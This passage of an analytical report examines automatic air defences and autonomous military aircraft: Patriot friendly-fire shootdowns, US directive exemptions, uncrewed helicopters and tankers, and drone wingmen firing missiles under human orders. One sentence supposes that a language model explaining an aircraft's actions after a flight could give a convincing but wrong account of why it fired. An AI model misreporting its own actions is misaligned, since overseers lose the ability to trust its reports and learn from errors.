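4. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, launched a missile in self-defence. The rules of engagement allowed this.

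The inquiry thought the classification criteria were far too broad. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make sense if missing an attack is the worst error, but they also match more friendly aircraft.

The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The crew had checked the switches and had no reason to follow the procedure for a broken transponder. A reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the attack. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the Patriot battery.

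The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. A fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. Planners had also set the Tornado's route home without considering where the Patriots were and what they could reach.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

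US Central Command's investigation blamed the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British account is more useful because transponders will sometimes fail, and an air defence that can kill a friendly crew after one such failure has other problems. The RAF's reviewing commander also addressed the transponder, recommending a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check with a controller after each take-off.

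### The American F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when a Patriot battery near Karbala, in central Iraq, identified one of them as an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the events from Central Command's summary. The battery told its command centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it and the troops it was protecting. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

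Agreement between the batteries would have been strong evidence only if they were unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose there are 100 friendly aircraft for every hostile missile, and a battery is ten times as likely to report a missile when there is one. A single report raises the odds of a missile from 1:100 to 1:10, so the target is still much more likely to be a friendly aircraft. An independent second report would make the odds even. But if the second battery uses similar equipment and always makes the same errors as the first, the odds stay at 1:10. Central Command did not explain in its summary why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile, so it is hard to know how independent the reports were.

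According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, attacks on friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* counts nine Iraqi missiles destroyed and two coalition aircraft shot down, which gives the same share (2/11 ≈ 18%). Patriot also targeted a third aircraft.

The 18% figure is the share of Patriot's engagements that were against friendly aircraft, not the share of friendly aircraft it misidentified. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights and ten hostile missiles pass a defence that mistakes one flight in 5,000 for a missile. It will shoot at two friendly aircraft. Even if it also hits all ten missiles, two of its 12 engagements, or about 17%, are mistakes. An error rate that would be tolerable during a huge missile attack can be unacceptable when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

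In 2005 the Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance and concluded that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" (quoted in MIT Technology Review) and that operators should have had a bigger part in choosing targets (reported by SpaceNews). According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Giving operators a bigger part would therefore have helped only if they also had better training and information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had to decide whether to fire, and they decided wrongly. By December 2004 the U.S. Army had started to change Patriot's hardware, software and procedures.

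### Machine errors and human errors

In each accident, people and equipment both contributed.

| Accident | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| A-6, 1996 | Phalanx could not identify a friendly aircraft | An officer ordered fire too early |
| Tornado, 2003 | The computer classified the jet as a missile; the jet's IFF failed | Programmers wrote broad criteria; nobody loaded the simpler IFF code; the crew fired without waiting |
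| F/A-18, 2003 | Unexplained in the public summary | Operators at two batteries and a command centre reinforced each other's mistake; the centre ordered the launch |

The division between computer error and human error is partly artificial. Patriot's computer applied its criteria to the Tornado correctly, but people had chosen criteria that also fitted friendly jets, so it would be misleading to call this either a computer malfunction or simply a bad decision by the crew.

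More recent cases show that friendly fire can happen without an automatic mode. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other, with no deaths or major injuries, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down off Oman, and its pilot ejected and survived. People familiar with the initial review believed that another American fighter had hit it, according to Gordon's *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (2026), but Central Command was still investigating the cause. Neither case is a documented failure of an automatic defence. If another fighter did hit the F-16, the failure occurred under the ordinary arrangement in which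 a pilot releases the weapon.

### Would the American conditions have prevented the accidents?

The US directive exempts automatic interceptors from senior review if they target equipment, are used for local defence against a time-critical or saturation attack, and have an operator who can intervene. The two Patriot accidents of 2003 predate the directive, but its conditions can still be tested against them.

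Limiting the weapon to materiel targets would not have saved either jet, because everyone involved thought the target was a missile. The rule restricts what a weapon is meant to attack but does not correct a false identification. The local-defence condition has the same weakness, since the Tornado's attackers thought they were protecting themselves and the battery near the front thought the F/A-18 was heading for it.

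The attacks also seemed time-critical. A stricter rule might have helped the Tornado by requiring the weapon's crew to use the minute they had, since the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft in that time. But the exemption only describes the kind of attack the weapon is for, and doesn't require anyone to wait as long as is safe before firing.

In both cases, people launched the missiles or ordered the launch, so they had more control than the directive requires over a supervised weapon. Operator supervision seems to be the condition most likely to catch a mistake, but a supervisor with the same display and training, and no other source of information, would probably have let the shots go ahead.

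None of the four conditions would clearly have prevented either accident. The directive's general rules on realistic testing, training and clear displays, which also apply to exempt weapons, are more promising. Testers might have discovered that the criteria were too broad if they had flown friendly aircraft with broken transponders towards a Patriot battery. But the exemption means that senior reviewers do not check the risks to non-targets for the type of weapon involved in both Patriot accidents.

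An interceptor on a tanker would face a version of this problem every day, because friendly fighters have to fly close to the tanker to refuel. Their closing speed should normally make them easy to distinguish from missiles. But a jet that dives past the tanker at high speed, perhaps to escape a missile, could look much more like a threat. A short-range interceptor would at least endanger fewer aircraft than a Patriot.

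### Defending an aircraft with nobody aboard

The directive's exemption for uncrewed vehicles is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks, and it also omits the local-defence condition. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. Kallenborn gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them and their crews, and its makers would not have needed a senior review.

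Breaking Defense also reads the separate 2023 extension to "networked" defence as allowing a weapon to keep firing after its remote supervisor loses the connection. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires by mistake. But the Department of Defense requires a supervised weapon to let operators end an engagement even after a failure, and its definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. A weapon that nobody could stop after the link broke would seem not to qualify as supervised.

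The main reason to put an automatic interceptor on a crewed aircraft is that the crew may die without it, whereas on an uncrewed aircraft it protects only equipment. This difference matters a great deal if the software might misidentify its target, because the interceptor could then kill people to save a drone. It matters little if the target really is a missile, since destroying it harms nobody except perhaps people hit by debris.

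Suppose a mistaken shot would destroy a friendly jet and crew valued at $100 million. Under the false-alarm formula, firing to protect a crewed aircraft of the same value is worthwhile if the threat is more than 50% likely to be real. Firing to protect a $25 million drone is worthwhile only if the odds that the threat is real exceed 100 to 25, or 4 to 1, which means a probability above 80%. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to trade lives for equipment at any price would set the drone's threshold higher.

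Losing an uncrewed aircraft can still put people in danger. According to the House committee's draft bill, shooting down one tanker "effectively defeats four or more tactical aircraft" that need its fuel. Some of their pilots might not have enough fuel to get home. This would also be true if the tanker had no crew. *Air Force contemplates unmanned tankers* (Williams, 2026) reports that the US Air Force was considering such tankers in September 2026. An F-35 pilot may also depend on an uncrewed wingman to jam a radar or intercept a missile.

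This is a good argument for defending those aircraft, but only while somebody needs them. It would not cover a cheap drone that its commanders expected to lose, or a wingman flying home alone, though the directive's exemption covers these too. A narrower exemption could restore the limits on local defence and time-critical attacks, and also require that people's safety depend on the uncrewed aircraft.

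An uncrewed aircraft can also wait longer before it fires, because a mistaken delay may lose only the aircraft. A few more seconds of tracking could show that the supposed missile is a friendly jet, as it probably would have with the Tornado. When nobody depends on an uncrewed aircraft, its software should therefore need stronger evidence before firing than software that protects a crew.

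## Cargo and refuelling flights without a crew

An unarmed tanker or cargo helicopter does not use force against anyone, and the US directive does not cover it. Officials who approve one without a crew therefore mostly need to know whether it will crash or get in the way of other aircraft, and whom an accident could hurt.

Removing the crew can also save lives. From late 2011 to 2014, the US Marine Corps used two uncrewed K-MAX helicopters to carry supplies to remote bases in Afghanistan. This kept some lorries off roads with buried bombs. One of the helicopters crashed in June 2013 near the end of a delivery. Nobody was hurt, but the crash might well have killed a pilot had one been on board.

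### Airworthiness instead of weapons review

An aircraft is airworthy if it is fit to fly safely. When nobody is on board, the main danger is to people below, and a simple formula estimates it:

expected deaths per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × area affected by a crash × people per unit of area

Suppose a helicopter crashes once in 10,000 flight hours, and each crash kills everyone within 1,000 square metres. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, that means one death per million flight hours. Over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, it means about one every 3,300 hours. Choosing the farmland route makes the flight 300 times safer for people on the ground without any change to the software, so an armed force can gain experience with an immature system over sparsely populated land. This is harder with a weapon, which has to go where the targets are.

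The formula leaves out mid-air collisions. Aviation rules generally require pilots to look out for other aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft needs a substitute, such as sensors that detect traffic or a block of airspace that controllers keep clear.

Developers seem to think that the ordinary safety rules can cover their software. Near Earth Autonomy, an American company that converts Army Black Hawk helicopters, says it designed its flight system to meet certification standards under existing regulations, according to FlightGlobal. Certification is still an aim, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy, Honeywell Advance Unmanned Black Hawk for Contested Logistics* describes the system as "being developed for accreditation".

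### How a cargo helicopter flies itself

Near Earth's helicopter, the RUC-60, is a surplus Black Hawk that can fly with or without a crew. The company wants it to carry up to 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes), and the Army has put $15 million into the work. Honeywell Aerospace (2025), a partner in the project, credits Near Earth with the first fully autonomous helicopter flight, in 2010, and with the software for a Navy programme that landed uncrewed helicopters at unprepared sites. Sikorsky, owned by Lockheed Martin, has converted another Black Hawk using a rival system called MATRIX.

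A person gives the helicopter a task, and the software flies it. The person needs to know what to deliver and where, but doesn't need to know how to fly. At an exercise in Michigan in August 2025, an Army National Guard sergeant with less than an hour's training planned and commanded missions on a tablet, according to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025). From a boat on Lake Huron, he ran a resupply mission 70 nautical miles away.

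The helicopter has to avoid obstacles that its map may not include, such as new masts. In a test at Tullahoma, Tennessee, on 19 November 2026, the RUC-60 followed the terrain at 300 feet (91 m) and used a long-range lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, to find obstacles and adjust its path. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) does not give the sensor's range, which determines how much time the helicopter has to react. Suppose it is flying 91 m above the ground at 60 m/s towards a mast 150 m high, and can climb at 5 m/s. If the lidar detects the mast from 300 m away, the helicopter can climb only 25 m in the 5 seconds before it reaches the mast, and will hit it unless it can turn. If the lidar detects the mast from 1,200 m away, the helicopter has 20 seconds to climb 100 m and clears the top by about 40 m.

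The RUC-60 also checked rough landing sites for slopes and other hazards. Lidar suits this task because it measures the shape of the ground, but it is less useful for judging whether the ground can support a loaded helicopter or what lies under long grass.

If the site looks unsafe, the software should abandon the landing and try again or go elsewhere. In the false-alarm formula, *C* is a few minutes and some fuel while *L* is the whole aircraft, so even a weak warning justifies abandoning the landing. *C* is higher when the fuel is nearly gone or when the helicopter has come to collect a wounded soldier. A person might then accept a landing that the software would refuse, but somebody would have to decide beforehand whether that person may overrule the software.

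Operators on the ground can also intervene. In the Tullahoma test, operators more than 45 nautical miles away ordered the helicopter to hold. But Near Earth is designing the RUC-60 to work without continuous communications, so an order to stop may arrive late or not at all. The helicopter must therefore be able to abort by itself.

Some of these flights put people close to the aircraft. In Michigan, soldiers attached a 2,900-pound water tank to the Black Hawk while the software held it in a hover, and others on board carried out two parachute drops. Lockheed Martin doesn't say whether safety pilots were also in the cockpit. The estimate for farmland is little use for judging the danger to a soldier under a hovering helicopter, who would bear much of the risk if the software let it drift. An operator with an hour's training may also be slow to recognise a bad approach, which makes the software's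 checks more important.

In October 2026, Airbus and its partners completed a seventh flight test event with an uncrewed version of the UH-72 helicopter, which people controlled from separate locations, according to Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). Separate stations let one team launch the aircraft and another receive it, but both must always know which team is in command.

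There is less evidence on the Chinook, a larger transport helicopter. MiGFlug's *How Autonomous Military Flight Actually Works* (2026) reports that Boeing's A2X system has made more than 150 autonomous approaches but gives no specific source for the number. By its description, the designers expected a crew member to be available to intervene, so A2X is closer to a landing aid than to a crewless cargo service.

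### Refuelling from an uncrewed tanker

The US Navy's MQ-25A Stingray is a carrier-based tanker with no cockpit. According to Boeing's *How MQ-25A flies safely with no onboard pilot* (2026), its operators, called air vehicle pilots, set waypoints and press buttons for commands such as taxi, take off and land. They have no stick or throttle, and the software manages the engine and flight controls. During the flight they monitor the aircraft and can change or abort the mission, which Boeing describes as a human "on the decision-making loop".

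The Navy's first MQ-25A Stingray flew for about two hours on 25 April 2026. Boeing's *First US Navy MQ-25A Stingray completes test flight* (2026) reports that the aircraft carried out a predetermined plan by itself after a few button presses. The U.S. Navy's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (2026) states that the pilots controlled the aircraft and executed a series of manoeuvres. Both accounts can be true, because people chose the manoeuvres and software flew them. The difference between the two descriptions would matter much more if the aircraft had been dropping bombs.

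Flight hours alone cannot yet show that the tanker is safe. A Boeing-owned prototype flew for about 125 hours in total. Even if nothing serious went wrong, the true rate of serious failures could be as high as 3 / 125, or 2.4 per 100 hours, by the same 95% bound as for Auto-GCAS. Boeing therefore relies heavily on laboratory tests and reports more than 200,000 hours of them on 600,000 lines of flight software. Engineers cut the satellite navigation, made the engine fail and broke the link to the operators, then checked the response. These tests are good evidence about the faults that engineers thought of, but Boeing does not say how many failures the tests found.

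If the MQ-25A loses its link, its software should return it to the airfield it left and land. That works on land, but a carrier sailing at 25 knots can be 75 nautical miles from the launch point after three hours. Turning for home may be safest for the tanker, but it could put a fighter pilot in serious trouble if the pilot is short of fuel and about to connect. Boeing's account of the test covers only the tanker's return.

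The MQ-25A refuels other aircraft through a hose with a basket, or drogue, on the end. The pilot of the receiving fighter steers a probe into the basket, so a person still does much of the flying in the most delicate part of the job. The prototype refuelled a Super Hornet this way in 2021, which Forces News' *MQ-25 Stingray* describes as the first time an uncrewed aircraft had refuelled another aircraft.

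Larger air force tankers often refuel other aircraft through a boom, a rigid pipe that fits into a socket on the receiving aircraft. Airbus has automated the steering of the boom on its A330 tanker, and Spanish authorities certified the system for daytime use in 2022. Once the operator switches it on, cameras and software keep the boom lined up with the socket and extend it when both aircraft are steady. The operator watches and can break off the refuelling. The system takes over a manual task, but the tanker still has a crew.

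By late 2026 the MQ-25A was in production but had not yet been to sea. In September the Navy ordered three production aircraft for $562 million, bringing the total under contract to 14, and it expects the first of the three in 2029 (D'Urso, 2026, *Boeing Awarded LRIP Contract for MQ-25 Stingray*). At the end of October the first airframe was flying from Illinois and the second was on its way there for final assembly (Satam, 2026, *Boeing Moves Second MQ-25A Stingray Airframe to Illinois for Final Assembly*). The aircraft had yet to go through trials of precision landing and of flying in a carrier's airspace (Shephard, *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*).

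The control link had been tested over a greater distance than the aircraft had flown. In a test announced on 19 October, the carrier *Ronald Reagan*, in the Pacific, used satellites to control an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away. Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026) places the aircraft at Boeing's site in Illinois and mentions no flight, so the aircraft may have stayed on the ground.

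### Ammunition, fuel and strikes

An unarmed aircraft can still help to kill people. During the Michigan exercise, the Black Hawk picked up launch tubes for HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, six times and moved them to another landing zone. If such tubes hold rockets, a battery may need the delivery to be able to fire that day. The Navy expects the MQ-25A tanker to extend the "effective strike capability" of a carrier's aircraft and to take over refuelling from Super Hornets, freeing them to fly strike missions.

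The helicopter and the tanker contribute to attacks, but they don't choose what the rockets or the Super Hornets hit. If contributing to an attack were enough to require a weapons review, fuel pumps and railway signals would need one too. A critic could reasonably object that calling these flights "support" hides their part in an attack. That objection applies more to commanders than to the software that flies the aircraft, because commanders should not treat a supply flight as harmless when they weigh an operation as a whole.

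### When an unarmed aircraft becomes an armed one

An aircraft can leave this category if it is later armed. The Predator drone began as an unarmed surveillance aircraft. The US Air Force first test-fired a missile from one in February 2001, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by that October. Under today's directive, the armed version would count as semi-autonomous, because a person picked each target.

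The same reasoning applies roughly to cargo aircraft and tankers. Arming one brings it under the directive's general rules on human judgment and testing, but whether it needs a senior review depends on what its software is allowed to do with the weapon.

| Change to an uncrewed supply aircraft | Do the directive's general rules apply? | Is a senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| It carries ammunition as freight | No | No |
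| It gains cameras or radar for surveillance | No, unless they form part of a weapon system | No |
| It jams enemy radars | Yes, if the jammer counts as a weapon system | No |
| It fires at targets that a person has selected | Yes | No |
| It shoots down incoming missiles in its own defence, under supervision | Yes | No |
| It selects and attacks other targets by itself | Yes | Yes, unless an exemption or waiver applies |

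Some modifications don't fit clearly into any of these rows. An aircraft could have attachment points and wiring for missiles but no missiles, and the directive has no obvious test for whether it is still unarmed. A cargo hook that releases its load at set coordinates could also release explosives. The directive excludes unguided munitions, but that would be a poor reason to exclude an aircraft whose software decided where to drop them.

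Small drones launched from a larger aircraft complicate the question of human control. *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700* (Cenciotti, 2026) reports that the crew of a Black Hawk in a 2026 US Army exercise launched an Altius-700 drone, which found a target autonomously, passed on the data and struck. The word "autonomously" does not establish who or what selected the target. If an uncrewed cargo Black Hawk launched the same drone, reviewers would need to examine how the drone chooses targets and who or what ordered the launch.

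The MQ-25A tanker will also do surveillance, according to Forces News, and Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reports that the programme is considering expanded roles. Amir (2026), in *Boeing is turning the MQ-25 Stingray drone into an electronic warfare heavyweight*, reports that the tanker will get new radio-frequency and encryption hardware. The headline goes further than that evidence, since such equipment could simply improve communications, and Amir notes that the Navy's reporting doesn't indicate an electronic warfare capability.

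The conversion of an unarmed aircraft into a weapon is most likely to escape notice in its early stages. An aircraft that was never a weapon has no exemption file to reopen, and engineers may test a missile on it without that counting as fielding. A sensible rule would require a new classification as soon as anyone plans to let the aircraft release something meant to cause harm, even in a test.

The new classification should also cover the old flight software. Boeing tested whether the MQ-25A, as a tanker, would get home after losing its link. If it carried missiles, testers would also have to show that it could not fire them while out of contact and would not bring them back over a crowded deck in an unsafe state. A lidar that can recognise a sloping field does not enable an aircraft to recognise an enemy tank. Arming a supply aircraft is therefore fairly easy if a person picks the targets,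 but much harder if the software has to.

The equipment used to control the MQ-25A tanker may be easier to reuse for armed aircraft than the tanker itself. In August 2026 the *Theodore Roosevelt* became the first carrier with a built-in control centre for uncrewed aircraft (Barrett, 2026, *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in Unmanned Air Warfare Center*). The Navy says the MQ-25A's control system will also control its future uncrewed carrier aircraft. These may include a heavily armed combat drone, which the Navy now appears to want (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026, *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone*).

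## Firing a weapon from an uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force already has two uncrewed fighters in production, and the Navy may want an armed drone for its carriers. Both Air Force aircraft are collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), like the wingman in the F-35 pilot's sortie, and prototypes of both fired their first air-to-air missiles in 2026.

Uncrewed aircraft have fired at other aircraft before. In 2002 an American Predator drone launched a missile at an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter, which then shot the drone down, and in 2017 a Reaper drone destroyed an aerial target, according to TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile*. Pilots on the ground flew those aircraft by remote control and did much the same job as a pilot in a cockpit. A CCA instead flies itself and is given tasks by an operator, who may also be flying a fighter, so software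 does far more of the work that leads up to a shot.

### The programme since June 2026

On 16 June 2026 the Air Force chose to produce both competing designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 (prototype YFQ-42A) and Anduril's FQ-44 (prototype YFQ-44A). According to Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026), the Air Force wants at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032 and hopes to field the first before 2030. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) reports that each aircraft costs about a third as much as an F-35A, which would make its price roughly $28 million. After a YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert, the type stopped flying for a month and resumed tests in May.

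The Air Force is buying the mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. Seck (2026) reports in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* that Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI won contracts to compete for it, and that the first of two six-month phases is already funded. A government-owned software standard should let the Air Force move a program from one type of aircraft to the other, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Deploys Open Autonomy System*. By February the YFQ-44A had flown with two programs.

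This makes bad software easier to replace, but a limit on firing that exists only in one company's program would disappear with that program. Separate, fixed code that blocks the weapon until an operator's order arrives would survive the change, as a run time assurance monitor does. In April 2026 the Air Force's Test Pilot School tried something similar on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that flew the Have Remy missile-evasion tests. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes safety rules designed to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users set, but does not specify whether those limits covered weapons.

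An experimental unit is working out how to fight with the aircraft. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, described the plans in February without mentioning the initial operational test that most Air Force programmes go through. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports that General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told reporters that this was deliberate and that he hated to call the unit's work "flight test". The Air Force may still run the formal test, but the directive requires realistic testing against an adaptive enemy even for semi-autonomous weapons, and pilots trying out tactics may not collect the evidence that testers would.

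### From a dummy missile to a real launch

The weapon tests began in February 2026, when a YFQ-44A carried an inert AIM-120, a medium-range radar-guided missile, to test how the aircraft handled with it. Engineers then checked the data link between the aircraft and the weapon, and confirmed in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. The simulation matters more for human control than the flights, because a command that arrives late, garbled or twice could fire a missile when nobody intended it.

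In a test that the Air Force announced on 15 July, a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target" that existed only as data. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, told Breaking Defense that the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft then fired "as instructed". Shushnar did not say where the operator was or where the track came from.

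General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said that the missile "was tracking the target". The missile's own radar can't have detected a digital target, so it was presumably following simulated information. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), an Air Force spokesperson described the missile as inert. That probably means it had a working motor but no explosive warhead. D'Urso (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* that in November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay over the China Lake range, again at a digital target.

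Both launches are good evidence that the software can relay a person's order to the missile. Neither involved a target aircraft that a sensor could miss or confuse with another, so they provide little evidence about whether the missile would be fired at the right one.

The U.S. Air Force's release on the July test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and reserves every decision to release a weapon for a human operator. In the same release, White said the tests had shown that CCA could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

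Whether those two statements agree depends on the parameters. If the pilot has chosen a particular aircraft and the software decides only the approach and the moment of launch, a person has still made the decision, and the directive would treat the weapon as semi-autonomous. If the parameters are a type of aircraft and an area of airspace, the software chooses the target, which breaks the promise. Shushnar's account of the July shot fits the first case, because the operator ordered an attack on one target.

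The promise is also programme policy, and the Air Force could change it. In February, officials emphasised that people would keep the authority to release weapons throughout developmental testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. The July wording is broader and has no end date, but the directive would still let the Air Force field a CCA that selects its own targets if the senior reviewers approved.

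### An AI agent that finds its own target

The Air Force tested the earlier part of the sequence on the X-62A. In April 2026, in a project called Have Heat, an AI agent flew the aircraft to intercept a crewed T-38 training jet. A heat-detecting pod under the X-62A tracked the T-38 and passed the data to the agent, which steered the X-62A into a position from which a fighter could attack. The agent flew 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

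When the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, the AI flew the aircraft but people locked on to the targets. This time the AI locked on by itself, a spokesman for the test wing told Air & Space Forces Magazine. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* reports that the two jets also exchanged data directly throughout the earlier fights, which made them easier. An enemy would not send the AI its position, so using a real sensor is a substantial advance. The pod also transmits nothing and works through radio jamming, so an aircraft could complete an intercept like this after losing contact with its operator.

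Lockheed Martin doesn't say how many intercepts the agent attempted. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 / 27, or about 11%, by the 95% bound used for Auto-GCAS. The published accounts describe a single known target. They don't mention the agent having to tell the T-38 apart from airliners, decoys or friendly jets, and misidentification killed the Tornado crew and the F/A-18 pilot in 2003.

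The X-62A chased a real aircraft but did not fire. The CCA prototypes fired in tests that had no real aircraft to chase. Together, the tests make it plausible that software can do everything up to the shot and also take it. Identification is the step with the least public evidence.

### One shot, from detection to impact

The Air Force has chosen the F-22 as the first aircraft from which pilots will command CCA, and in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave an FQ-44 "high-level directives" in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Suppose an F-22 pilot has an FQ-44 flying 30 km ahead, and an unknown aircraft appears in front of the FQ-44. The table follows the engagement and separates what officials and companies have disclosed from what is only a reasonable inference.

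| Step | What the mission autonomy does | What the pilot receives | What the pilot decides | Public or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Searches with the wingman's sensors and finds a contact | Perhaps nothing yet | Where the wingman should search | Public for the X-62A, inferred for the FQ-44 |
| Track | Works out the contact's position, speed and course | A symbol on a display | Whether the contact matters | Tracking is public for the X-62A; the display is inferred |
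| Identify | Compares the contact with known types | A proposed identity, perhaps with a confidence level | Whether to believe it | Inferred |
| Decide | Waits, and may suggest which aircraft should shoot | An option to attack | Whether to attack this target | The operator's order is public; the suggestion is inferred |
| Act | Flies into range and launches the missile | Confirmation of the launch | Whether to cancel, if the design allows it | Launch on an order is public; a way to cancel is inferred |
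| Assess | Checks whether the target is still flying | The result | Whether to order another shot | Inferred |

The pilot's order probably goes back to the wingman as a short encrypted message. It would need to contain at least the target's track number and the task, and it ought to contain an expiry time. The wingman would check that the message came from its operator, match the number to its own track, and begin the attack. None of these details is public, but matching the tracks is an obvious point of failure. If the two aircraft number their tracks differently, the pilot could approve an attack on one target and the wingman could attack another.

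Engineers also have to choose how much to show the pilot. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase of fighters and CCA, said that pilots new to CCA wanted all the information and control over every small action, but as they grew more comfortable, they began to say "Nah, I don't need to see that." Showing less is welcome for navigation, but for identification it could leave the pilot approving a label without seeing the evidence for it, in a busy cockpit where the pilot's attention is already limited.

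Jensen wants pilots to be able to ask a large language model after a flight what the autonomy software did and why. That would help a squadron learn from a bad shot, provided the answers came from recorded sensor data and commands. An explanation that another program composed afterwards could sound convincing but be wrong about why the aircraft fired.

Time may pass between the order to attack and the launch. In Shushnar's description, the operator gave the aircraft a task, which is different from pulling a trigger. If the wingman needs a minute to get into range, a target flying at 300 m/s travels 18 km in that time and could cross a border or pass close to an airliner. Designers can require the pilot to confirm the order just before launch, or let the attack go ahead unless the pilot cancels it.

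The choice between requiring a confirmation and allowing a cancellation matters most when messages are lost or late. Suppose one message in ten fails to arrive in time. A wingman that needs a confirmation will fail to take one in ten of the shots the pilot still wants, while one that fires unless the pilot cancels will take one in ten of the shots the pilot has decided to stop. A person chooses the target in both designs, so the weapon could count as semi-autonomous either way. But only requiring a confirmation keeps a human in the loop up to the launch; allowing a cancellation puts the pilot on the loop for the last minute. The Air Force does not say which design it uses in its public accounts of the two launches.

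### After the missile leaves

The AIM-120 has its own radar seeker, so it can finish the attack without further human input. Like other fire-and-forget missiles, it still counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose the target.

Whether the missile finds that target depends partly on updates it receives in flight. Suppose the missile averages 1,000 m/s towards a predicted meeting point 40 km away and switches on its seeker for the last 10 km, 30 seconds after launch. If the target is flying at 300 m/s and turns through 90 degrees right after launch, it will be about 12.7 km from its predicted position when the seeker switches on. Suppose the seeker can detect aircraft up to 3 km to either side at that range. Without updates, it would miss the target and might find another aircraft instead. If the last update arrived 5 seconds before the seeker switched on, a 90-degree turn after that update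 would put the target at most about 2.1 km from its predicted position, within the seeker's view. These figures are illustrative and don't describe the AIM-120's actual performance.

A person's control over which target the missile hits can therefore weaken after launch, even though the missile's legal classification stays the same. Under the directive, the crew's tactics should keep other aircraft out of the seeker's view, but on a CCA, software does much of this work. The mission autonomy must hold fire if other aircraft are too close to the target and, after launch, keep tracking the target and send updates to the missile. Even a pilot who approves the right target depends on the software to do all three.

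### When the enemy jams the link

If 500 aircraft need permission to fire, an opponent has a strong reason to jam their links. The Air Force can make jamming harder by using more than one kind of link. In May 2026, General Atomics announced that an F-35 had controlled the company's MQ-20 drone through satellites in low orbit, as Seck reports. But any link could still fail, and Army Recognition describes mission autonomy as a way to keep uncrewed aircraft effective when communications are degraded.

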